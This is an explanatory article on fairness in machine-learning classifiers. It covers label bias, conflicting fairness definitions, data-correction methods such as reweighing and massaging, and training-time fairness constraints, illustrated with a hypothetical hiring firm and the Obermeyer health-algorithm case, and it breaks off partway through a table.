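# Fairness constraints in model training, corrected training data, and changing norms of fairness

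## What does it mean to correct a model for unfairness?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people. Much of it concerns classifiers, models that learn from records of earlier cases to sort new ones into classes, such as applicants to interview and applicants to reject. Employers, lenders and courts all use them. If the people who made the earlier decisions treated one group worse than another, a model that fits the records well will tend to do the same. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race or sex, for which unequal treatment is legally restricted or morally suspect.

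Correcting a model for unfairness means changing its training data, its training procedure or how its output is used, so that its decisions meet a stated standard of fairness between groups. The developer must choose both the standard and which of these to change, and either choice may look wrong years later.

### How a classifier learns

A hypothetical firm has records of 1,000 past applicants. It hired 300 of the 600 applicants in group A (50%) and 80 of the 400 in group B (20%). The firm now wants a model to screen new applicants.

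Each record pairs some features of a person, such as exam results and years of experience, with a label, "hired" or "not hired". From these pairs a learning algorithm builds a score between 0 and 1. Ideally, the score for a given set of features equals the share of past applicants with those features whom the firm hired. Least squares, for example, picks the score that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between scores and labels. The firm then sets a threshold and accepts everyone who scores above it. If both kinds of mistake count equally, a threshold of 1/2 on the ideal score produces the fewest errors, as the textbook chapter *Classification* explains. Choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data is called empirical risk minimization.

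This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for hiring someone from bad ones. It can also widen a gap between groups. If group membership were the model's only feature, the best score would be 0.5 for everyone in group A and 0.2 for everyone in group B. Any threshold between those scores would accept all of group A and nobody in group B.

### How past discrimination gets into the data

Unfairness enters a model most directly through its labels, the recorded outcomes it learns from. Researchers use the term label bias when these outcomes are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group. In the 1970s a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to do the first screening of applications, and adjusted it until its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. The panel had been marking down women and applicants from ethnic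 minorities, and the program reproduced this bias without adding any of its own. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *BMJ*, as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

Training data can also include too few people from some groups. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), a statement to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, pointed out that an employer who has long turned a group away will have few records of that group succeeding in the job. This under-representation does most damage when the signs of a good worker differ between groups. If the few older employees who excel have different credentials from the many younger ones who do, the algorithm will mostly pick up the credentials of the younger employees.

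Proxies are features that carry information about the protected attribute. Deleting the column for race or sex rarely removes that information, because many weak proxies can combine into a strong one. *Classification* gives the example of a browsing history, in which no single website reveals much about a person's sex but the whole list does. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a survey by Caton and Haas (2020), lists postcodes as a possible proxy for race, and occupation and working hours as possible proxies for gender. At St George's, the application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth.

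Deleting the proxies as well is not an easy solution, because some of them are relevant to the decision. For example, the age at which someone began programming is correlated with gender, but *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, notes that years of programming experience are relevant to a programming job.

### What the hiring rates leave open

The firm may have hired 50% of group A and 20% of group B because its managers were prejudiced, because group B had worse schools, or because its advertisements reached the strongest candidates in group A and missed those in group B. Several of these could be true together, and nobody can tell from the counts how much each contributed.

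Two different histories could have produced the same 1,000 records. In one, the firm judged everybody accurately, and 20% of the applicants in group B were suited to the job. In the other, half of group B were suited to it, just as in group A, and the firm turned away 120 suitable people. More columns of data will not in general show which history is true, because, as *Classification* stresses, statistics about features, groups and outcomes do not reveal the mechanism that produced a disparity. Anyone who corrects the model therefore has to make an assumption about the cause. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) found that where data come from past intentional discrimination, there is frequently "no obvious method" of adjusting them to remove the taint.

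### Four definitions of fairness

The standards are easy to write down. Let G be a person's group, Y the true outcome (1 if positive, 0 if negative), Ŷ the model's decision (1 for accept) and S the model's score. Then P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the model accepts.

Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive decisions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

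Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) objected to this formula in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because it does not include the true outcome. A firm could satisfy it by choosing carefully in group A and carelessly in group B. A model that predicted every outcome correctly would violate it whenever the groups had different base rates (the share of each group whose true outcome is positive).

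Their alternative was equal opportunity. People whose true outcome is positive are accepted at the same rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds a second condition, that the rate of wrongly accepting people whose true outcome is negative is also equal:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

A perfect predictor passes both tests.

Calibration within groups concerns the score. For every value s,

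P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

If a score is calibrated within groups, 30% of the people who score 0.3 turn out positive, whichever group they belong to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) observed in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without this property, a decision-maker has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently. For yes-or-no decisions, the nearest equivalent is equal precision, which means that the share of accepted people whose true outcome is positive is the same in each group.

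Unlike the other three definitions, calibration often arises without any fairness intervention. *Classification* reports that a standard model, trained on US census data to predict income with no such intervention, produced scores that were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Corrections therefore usually aim at one of the other definitions.

### Why the definitions conflict

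When the base rates differ, no useful model can meet all four criteria, even though a firm might reasonably want it to. A perfect predictor fails demographic parity, and an imperfect one faces further conflicts between the criteria. We can show this with the invented firm's numbers. If we treat hiring as the true outcome for now, the base rates are 50% and 20%.

Calibration can conflict with demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups. The average of a calibrated score within a group must equal the group's base rate. If two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, their scores must have different distributions, so at some thresholds their acceptance rates must differ.

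Demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict when the groups have different shares of suitable people. Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B are suitable. Equalized odds requires the model to accept the same share T of suitable people in both groups, and the same share F of unsuitable people. The model then accepts 0.5T + 0.5F of group A and 0.2T + 0.8F of group B. Demographic parity requires these two rates to be equal, which is possible only if T = F. In that case the model accepts suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate and is useless.

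For equalized odds and equal precision there is an identity from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. With base rate p,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

If precision and the true positive rate are both 80% in each group, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in group B. The model then wrongly accepts 60 of the 300 people in group A whom the firm rejected, and 16 of the 320 in group B.

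The table compares that model with two others on the same 1,000 people. The last row shows the fewest errors possible if the firm still accepts 380 people in total, but at the same rate for every group.

| Model | Accepted, A / B | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Precision, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision | 50% / 20% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 5% | 80% / 80% |
| Equalized odds | 50% / 32% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 80% / 50% |
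| Demographic parity | 38% / 38% | 76% / 100% | 0% / 22.5% | 100% / 53% |

Equal opportunity is the weakest of the conditions that use the true outcome. The first model has equal precision, and it also satisfies equal opportunity when measured against the firm's own records. But in the history where the firm turned away 120 suitable people from group B, the model falls far short of equal opportunity. Group B then has 200 suitable applicants, and the model accepts only 80 people from the group, so it accepts at most 40% of the suitable ones, compared with 80% in group A.

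These conflicts hold for every method of prediction, including human judgment. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can be calibrated within groups and also have equal group averages, both among people who have the predicted outcome and among those who don't, only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Meeting these conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extended the point to pairs of criteria, showing that when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score satisfies any two of calibration, demographic parity at every threshold, and equalized odds at every threshold. Researchers on educational and employment testing had encountered similar conflicts by the 1970s.

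The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The developer replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Both claims were true because, when these rates differ, an imperfect score with equal precision for both groups must have unequal error rates.

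How severe the conflict is depends on how accurate the model is. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows this for yes-or-no outcomes and a score that is calibrated over the whole population. Miscalibration within groups and imbalance in scores between groups, suitably weighted, add up to the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the actual positives and its share of the actual negatives. Group A supplies 300 of the firm's 380 hires (79%) and 300 of its 620 rejections (48%), so the total is about 0.31 times the error. Halving the error would halve the total, but a correction that doesn't change this error can only shift unfairness between miscalibration and imbalance. Because the terms can be positive or negative, a small total may still conceal large violations in opposite directions.

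Smola and Smola also proved that a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another, as long as the two groups' data differ at all, even if their base rates are equal. Calling a model "corrected" therefore always means that it was corrected according to a particular criterion.

### Three places to make a correction

Once the firm has picked a criterion, it can correct for unfairness before, during or after training. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a survey by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), uses the common names for these stages: pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

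Data correction means changing the training set before learning begins. The firm might give more weight to the 80 hires from group B, change some of the labels, transform the features so they carry less information about group membership, or add and remove records. It then trains an ordinary model on the result.

A fairness constraint leaves the 1,000 records as they are and changes the problem that the training procedure has to solve. Instead of looking for the model with the fewest errors, the procedure looks for the one with the fewest errors among models that satisfy a condition, for instance that the acceptance rates of the two groups differ by no more than some tolerance ε:

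minimise P(Ŷ ≠ Y) subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)| ≤ ε

With ε = 0 this is exact demographic parity. Other definitions can take its place in the condition.

In threshold adjustment, the main form of post-processing, the firm leaves the data and the trained model unchanged and sets a different cut-off score for each group, say 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Hardt and colleagues showed how to find the cut-offs that satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds with the fewest errors. To satisfy equalized odds, the firm sometimes also has to accept some borderline applicants at random.

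All of these leave the model fixed as of a particular date, and two things can change afterwards. Population drift is a change in the people the model is applied to, or in how their features relate to outcomes. For example, a new training college might open, so that group B's applicants arrive better prepared than one would expect from the records. Norm drift is a change in what people or institutions count as fair. For example, a firm that was content with equal opportunity might come under pressure to show equal hiring rates, even though its applicants are the same as before.

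## How is training data corrected?

A developer who corrects the data before training can then train any kind of model on it. In *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) write that this suits even someone who controls the data but not the model. They say the usual complaint is that these methods are intrusive because they change the dataset. The methods range from changing how much a record counts to the more intrusive step of having the model predict a different outcome.

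### Reweighing and resampling

Reweighing leaves every record intact and changes how much it counts. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, compare the actual number of people in each combination of group and label with the number one would expect if group and label were unrelated. In the hypothetical firm's records, 40% of applicants belong to group B and 38% of all applicants got the job. If the two were unrelated, 40% × 38% = 15.2% of the records, or 152, would be hired members of group B. There are only 80, so each gets a weight of 152/80 = 1.9. In general,

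weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

| Records | Actual number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, group A | 300 | 0.76 | 228 |
| Rejected, group A | 300 | 1.24 | 372 |
| Hired, group B | 80 | 1.9 | 152 |
| Rejected, group B | 320 | 0.775 | 248 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 38% in both groups, and the total number of hires is still 380.

The learning algorithm applies the weights when it adds up its errors. Suppose ten applicants from group B have identical features and the firm hired four of them. Without weights, their ideal score is 0.4, which is below the threshold of 1/2. With weights, the four hires count as 7.6 and the six rejections as 4.65, so the score rises to 0.62. Ten applicants from group A, of whom the firm hired six, would drop from 0.6 to 0.48. For a model that takes group membership as an input, reweighing therefore works much like threshold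 adjustment, with the same effect as applying cut-offs of 0.29 for group B and 0.62 for group A to the unweighted scores.

For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders propose resampling, which duplicates and deletes records until each cell of the table reaches its weighted number. The simplest version picks the records at random. Another, preferential sampling, picks borderline cases, on the theory that discrimination is most likely to have decided those. To use it, the firm would first train an ordinary model to score everyone. In group B, it would then duplicate the 72 lowest-scoring hires and delete the 72 highest-scoring rejected applicants. In group A, it would delete the 72 lowest-scoring hires and duplicate the 72 highest-scoring rejected applicants.

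### Massaging

Kamiran and Calders also describe a method that changes the labels themselves, which they call massaging. It too starts with an ordinary model that scores all the applicants. The firm lists the rejected members of group B from the highest score down, and the hired members of group A from the lowest score up. It relabels the people at the top of the first list as hired and the same number at the top of the second list as rejected, and trains a new model on the result. The number of changes needed in each group is

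M = gap in hiring rates × (size of A × size of B) / total

For the firm, this is 0.3 × (600 × 400)/1,000 = 72. Group B then has 152 hires out of 400 and group A has 228 out of 600, so both rates are again 38%. Fewer changes could not equalise the rates while keeping the total at 380.

### What equal rates imply about the past

Both methods reach the same 38%, but they rest on different claims about what happened. Someone who reweighs the records accepts that the firm made the decisions it recorded, and says only that people like the 80 hired members of group B are scarcer in the data than they should be. Someone who massages the records says that 72 particular people in group B should have got the job and 72 in group A should not have. Those claims may be false, and the people they concern could dispute them.

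Whether these changes make the labels more accurate depends on how the firm made its past decisions. In the first history from the previous section, the firm judged everybody accurately, so massaging adds 144 false labels to a file that had none. In the second, the firm judged group A accurately but turned away 120 suitable people from group B, so the file starts with 120 false labels. Massaging corrects at most 72 of these and falsifies 72 labels in group A, which leaves at least 120 false labels. Massaging can make every label correct only under a third history, in which the firm gave 72 unsuitable people from group A jobs that should have gone to 72 suitable people from group B, and only if the scores pick out the right people.

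Reweighing has a similar problem. If the firm did turn away 120 suitable people, half of each group was suitable. To restore those proportions, the firm should give group B's hires a weight of 2.5 and its rejections a weight of 0.625, and leave group A alone. Whether a model trained this way would also learn the right hiring rule depends on how the firm came to reject those 120 people. The standard formula raises group B's hiring rate only to 38% because Kamiran and Calders assume that the number of positive decisions should stay roughly the same, as it must when a bank has a fixed number of loans to give. They also measured accuracy against the original labels, on the grounds that any alternative would mean assuming who had been mislabelled.

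This is a reasonable choice for an experiment. But a firm that wants to undo a particular injustice has to make that assumption itself, because the formula can't supply it.

### Finding the wrong labels

Some newer methods do try to identify which labels are wrong. *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) adapts a technique for correcting label noise, meaning errors in recorded labels. The technique trains an ensemble of classifiers that vote on each record. If 90 of 100 classifiers vote to hire someone the firm rejected, the label is suspect, and the larger the majority against it, the more suspect it is. The original technique flips a fixed number of the most suspect labels. Fair-OBNC also starts with the most suspect labels but flips a label only if this narrows the gap between the groups. It stops when it reaches a maximum number of flips, the remaining labels are not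 suspect enough, or the gap is small enough.

To test Fair-OBNC, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues corrupted labels in a fraud detection dataset, with a probability that varied by group, so they knew which labels were wrong. Fair-OBNC recovered the original labels better than the other label-correction methods they tried. Models trained on its corrected labels scored 150% higher on average on a measure of demographic parity than models trained on the corrupted labels, although some other kinds of data correction gave better predictive performance.

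Real prejudice may be harder to find than injected noise, because it is often consistent. The selection panel at St George's was consistent enough for a program to reproduce its bias. An ensemble trained on that panel's decisions would mostly have agreed with them, so it would have flagged few of the biased ones. Fair-OBNC lets the user hide the protected attribute and its proxies from the ensemble, which helps to the extent that the user knows the proxies.

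Another option is to leave doubtful labels unchanged and train on the more trustworthy records. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds on a rule that compares two models on each record. If the model in training gets a record wrong but a reference model trained on clean data gets it right, the record is probably worth learning from. If both get it wrong, the label may be bad.

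Developers usually lack clean data, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference model with a zero-shot predictor, a large pre-trained model that has not been trained on the task. To counter any biases in this model, they added a term that estimates how much the labels depend on group membership by pairing one group's features with labels drawn from the other group. They also resampled the selected records, as Kamiran and Calders did. In their image-classification experiments, the method trained faster and was more accurate than the alternatives. It targets a distribution in which the protected attribute does not influence the labels, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes such a distribution in practice.

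### Why balanced data can still produce an unbalanced model

A model trained on data with equal hiring rates may still have unequal acceptance rates, because it can rebuild the difference from proxies. Deleting the protected attribute shows how strong this effect is. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees on four datasets, with and without the protected attribute, and measured the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

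| Dataset | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.1 points | 9.3 points |
| US census income | 16.5 points | 16.7 points |
| US communities and crime | 40.1 points | 38.1 points |
| Dutch census | 34.9 points | 17.9 points |

Reweighing can fail for the same reason. Suppose that 480 of the 600 applicants in group A hold a professional certificate, but only 80 of the 400 in group B do. In both groups, the firm hired 60% of those with the certificate and 10% of those without it, which gives the original 300 and 80 hires. A model that sees only the certificate gives holders a score of 0.6 and everyone else 0.1 before reweighing, and 0.54 and 0.16 after. With a threshold of 1/2, both versions accept only the certificate holders, who make up 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The reweighed model therefore has a gap of 60 points between the groups, even though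 the weighted data it was trained on have none.

This is an extreme case. In Kamiran and Calders' experiments, the corrections usually shrank the gap. On the US census data, preferential sampling cut it from 16.5 to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. But a developer should measure the gap in the model's decisions as well as in the data.

The certificate also makes it unclear whether the firm should remove the gap. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders point out in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* that other attributes, such as education, may explain part of a difference between groups, and that methods which remove the whole difference ignore this. Here the certificate explains all of it, but the firm's records don't show whether the job really requires the certificate. If it does, equal hiring rates would mean treating group A's certificate holders worse than group B's.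 If the certificate is a formality that group B's schools don't offer, the difference in who holds one is part of the injustice.

### Repairing the features

If proxies are the problem, the developer can alter the features until they no longer carry information about the group. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) starts from the idea that an unequal decision is a clue to group membership. Suppose the firm hires 50% of group A and 20% of group B, and someone who sees only these decisions guesses "A" for every hire and "B" for every rejection. They will be wrong about 50% of group A and 20% of group B, an average error of 35%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. So if nobody could guess the group from the features better than by tossing a coin, no model that uses only those features could produce this gap in hiring rates.

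Their method, often called quantile repair, treats one numerical feature at a time:

1. Find each person's rank within their own group.
2. For each rank, find the value that each group has at that rank, and take the median of those values.
3. Replace each person's value with the median for their rank.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. After repair, both groups have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are each two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both end up with 625. The repair preserves the order of people within each group, so a model can still rank stronger candidates above weaker ones of the same sex.

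A partial repair moves each value only a fraction λ of the way:

repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × median value at that rank

With λ = 1/2, the man's score becomes 562.5 and the woman's 687.5.

The method needs features with a natural order, so Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered categories from their data. The firm would also have to repair each new applicant's features, which requires knowing the applicant's group. And because the method handles each feature separately, combinations of features may still reveal the group. For example, high exam results might go with long experience in group A and with short experience in group B. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) describes a more general repair, which moves both groups' data to a common distribution while changing the data as little as possible. After a total repair of this kind, any classifier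 accepts both groups at the same rate.

A repair destroys more useful information in some datasets than in others. Feldman and colleagues measured utility as one minus the average of the error rates on positive and negative cases, so that random guessing scores 50%. On census data used to predict income, with gender as the protected attribute, a full repair lowered utility only from about 74% to 72%. On a German credit dataset, with age as the protected attribute, it lowered utility from about 72% to 50%, which means the repaired data were no better than guessing for telling good borrowers from bad.

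### Learning a fair representation

Quantile repair follows the same procedure regardless of which information the model will need. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm that searches for new features that hide which group a person belongs to while keeping as much other information as possible. The algorithm creates prototypes, which are artificial typical individuals. It then describes each real person by a list of probabilities, one per prototype, which are higher for prototypes that resemble the person.

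The algorithm chooses the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of three quantities. The first is the difference between the groups' average probabilities of belonging to each prototype, summed over all prototypes. If members of group A belong to a prototype with an average probability of 12%, members of group B should too. The second is the error in reconstructing people's original features from their prototypes, and the third is the error in predicting the label. The developer sets the weights, and so decides how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

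Zemel and colleagues intended an impartial party to build the representation. Companies would receive only the new features and could train any models they liked. On the census income data, the groups' average probabilities differed by at most 0.0027 for any prototype. The representation also worked for predicting age, although it was built for predicting income. Compared with a model trained on the raw features, accuracy fell by less than 7%, and the gap between men and women fell by more than 97%.

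In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) pursued the same goal by adding a second model, called an adversary. The adversary is trained to predict the group from the representation, while the first model is trained to prevent this. The researchers showed that the developer must match the adversary's objective to the desired definition of fairness, such as demographic parity or equalized odds.

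However, *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proved that no representation, even one made by an impartial party, can guarantee fair classifiers across different tasks. Even demographic parity can fail when the population changes. For example, a prototype that matched 12% of each group last year may match 20% of group B after a new training college opens. Equalized odds depends on the true outcomes, so a representation cannot guarantee it without accounting for the task. Outside trivial cases, no representation can guarantee it for two different tasks and still allow accurate predictions in both. The successful transfer from income to age is therefore evidence only about one pair of tasks in one dataset.

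### Counterfactual and synthetic records

Developers can also add records of people who don't exist. The simplest kind of counterfactual record is a copy of a real one with only the group switched. If the firm did this for all 1,000 applicants, it would have 2,000 records, with 1,000 in each group and a hiring rate of 38% in both. But this would achieve no more than deleting the group column. Group membership would be unrelated to everything else in the file, so the model would learn to ignore it and keep using the proxies. A more faithful counterfactual would also change whatever else would have been different if the person had belonged to the other group, such as their school or surname. That requires a theory of how group membership affects people's lives, which the records don't contain.

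*Repairing without Retraining* (2019) uses the term "counterfactual" for a whole distribution. Its method leaves an existing model in place and randomly perturbs the features of people in the disadvantaged group before the model sees them, to narrow a chosen gap, such as the one in false positive rates. The randomness is awkward in practice because a rejected loan applicant could apply again and get a different answer.

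Synthetic records are artificial ones that resemble the real data. A common way to produce them is a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces fake records and another is trained to tell them from real ones, each improving in response to the other. *TabFairGAN* (2021) applies this technique to tables of records to try to generate fair data. But these networks need plenty of real data and cannot generate anything completely different from it, as Whang, Roh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning*. A network trained on the firm's 80 hires from group B could produce thousands of variations on them, but it could not show what kinds of suitable applicant the firm had never hired.

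### Collecting better data

Collecting new data is often the most direct remedy for under-representation. Whang and colleagues mention paying online workers to find face images of a particular demographic group. But more data does not help much if the labels are bad. In one experiment they describe, a model trained on low-quality labels eventually stopped improving, even with more examples, and could be improved further only by having several people relabel each example and using the majority label. This works well for careless mistakes but does little about a prejudice that most of the labellers share.

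The hiring firm also faces what Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call the selective labels problem. It can find out how well its 380 hires did in the job, but not how well the other 620 applicants would have done. It could have new assessors judge the old applications without knowing the applicants' groups, or hire some people it would normally reject and see how they do. Both options cost money, and the second takes time.

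### Choosing a better label

Sometimes the labels are accurate but record the wrong thing. In the best-known case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients whose risk score was above the 97th percentile qualified automatically.

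The algorithm did not use race. Its label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year, and its predictions of those costs were close to calibrated for both races. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But the researchers also had medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, which showed that at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

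This is because less is spent on caring for Black patients than for equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. An audit that compared its predictions only with actual costs would have found little wrong.

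The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, but with different labels. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

| Label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
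| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to illness nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group, without any weights, repaired features or fairness constraints.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with costs, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. A more widely quoted estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation, and none of the retrained models produced that result. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients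 below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off.

Doctors had some discretion over who joined the programme, but their judgment did not make up for the bad label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

The new label also has weaknesses. A chronic condition enters the records only after a diagnosis, and Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), so the count may still understate how ill Black patients are. The hospital could at least compare the count with blood tests and blood pressure readings. The hiring firm has no equivalent measurements. It could train its model to predict supervisors' ratings instead of hiring decisions, but Obermeyer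 and colleagues note that racial and gender biases affect those ratings too.

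## How is a fairness constraint imposed during training?

A developer who corrects the data balances the records and hopes that the model's decisions will be balanced too. A fairness constraint applies to the decisions themselves and leaves any false labels in place. In shorthand, the training procedure has to solve this problem:

minimise error(h) subject to gap(h) ≤ ε

Here error(h) is the error rate of model h, gap(h) is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates, and ε is the tolerance. Suppose the firm sets ε = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Its ordinary model accepts 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so the gap is 30 points.

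### Turning a limit into a price

Most learning algorithms can minimise a quantity but cannot obey a separate condition while doing so. The usual solution is to combine the two in a single formula, called the Lagrangian:

L(h, λ) = error(h) + λ × (gap(h) − ε)

The multiplier λ, which is zero or more, sets the weight of the gap relative to the error rate. With λ = 0.12, a model whose gap is 1 point wider must have an error rate at least 0.12 points lower to be worth choosing. The procedure raises λ if the best model at the current value still has too wide a gap, and lowers it if the gap falls below the tolerance. At the solution, either the gap is exactly at the tolerance or λ is zero because the most accurate model already meets the tolerance.

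Methods differ in how they set λ and in what they use to measure the gap.

### Penalty terms

The simplest method is to fix a value of λ and train the model to minimise the error plus λ times the gap. The gap in acceptance rates is hard to minimise directly because neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the model's parameters, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A small adjustment usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the acceptance rates stay the same and don't indicate which direction would reduce the gap. Developers therefore use a smoother substitute, such as the difference between the groups' average scores.

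*Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) penalizes the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups of patients. The penalty raises the probability of the correct diagnosis for patients in the worst-served group and lowers it for patients in the best-served group, since either change narrows the difference.

The main drawback of the penalty method is that nobody knows in advance how wide a gap a given λ will leave. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The penalty method's results depended heavily on λ, which the researchers had to tune in preliminary runs. Algorithms that took a tolerance for the gap as input and adjusted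 the multiplier themselves were less sensitive to their settings.

### A constraint on the decision boundary

Some simpler models, such as logistic regression, draw a boundary through the space of features and accept everyone on one side of it. For these, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, proposed a substitute for the gap that makes the problem easy to solve. Let dᵢ be person i's distance from the boundary, positive if the model accepts them and negative if it rejects them. Let zᵢ be 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A, with average z̄. The constraint limits the covariance between group and distance:

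−c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) dᵢ ≤ c

In the firm's data z̄ is 0.4, so the expression in the middle equals 0.24 times the difference between the groups' average distances. Setting c = 0 therefore requires both groups to have the same average distance from the boundary.

This constraint is convex, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. A constraint on the ratio of acceptance rates is not convex. However, equal average distances do not guarantee equal acceptance rates. Suppose group B has one person at +4 and four at −1, and group A has four people at +1 and one at −4. Both averages are zero, but the model accepts 20% of group B and 80% of group A. Zafar and colleagues could not derive a formula relating c to the acceptance rates, but tightening c brought the rates closer together on the two real datasets they tried.

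They also reversed the problem, so that a firm that knows how much accuracy it can give up can minimise the covariance while keeping the loss no more than, say, 5% above the ordinary model's.

### The reductions approach

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to impose a fairness constraint with almost any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples. They reduced the constrained problem to a series of ordinary classification problems by treating the Lagrangian as a game in which one player chooses the model and the other chooses the multiplier.

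In the first round, λ is zero and every mistake has a weight of 1. The learning algorithm returns the firm's ordinary model, with its gap of 30 points. That gap is 25 points over the tolerance, so the second player raises λ, say to 0.12.

Accepting another person from group A widens the gap by 1/600, and accepting another from group B narrows it by 1/400. Over 1,000 records, the higher multiplier therefore adds 0.12 × 1,000/600 = 0.2 to the loss for accepting anyone from group A and subtracts 0.12 × 1,000/400 = 0.3 from the loss for accepting anyone from group B.

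Suppose the firm hired four of ten group B applicants with identical features. In the first round, the penalty is 4 for rejecting all ten and 6 for accepting them, so the model rejects them. In the second round, the penalty for accepting them falls to 6 − 3 = 3, so the new model accepts them. For ten group A applicants, six of whom the firm hired, the penalty for accepting them rises from 4 to 6, which is no lower than the penalty for rejecting them.

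The second player then measures the new model's gap and raises or lowers λ, and the rounds continue until neither player can gain much by changing strategy. For each decision, the final classifier picks one of the models from all the rounds at random. Agarwal and colleagues proved that its error on the training data is within a small margin of the lowest the constraint allows, and that more rounds can shrink this margin. If there are only two groups, a developer who wants a single model can instead try a range of values for λ and keep the best result.

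The learning algorithm receives the new costs as weights on the original records. The table compares the second round's weights with those from Kamiran and Calders' reweighing formula for the same data.

| Records | Weight in round two | Weight from reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, group A | 0.8 | 0.76 |
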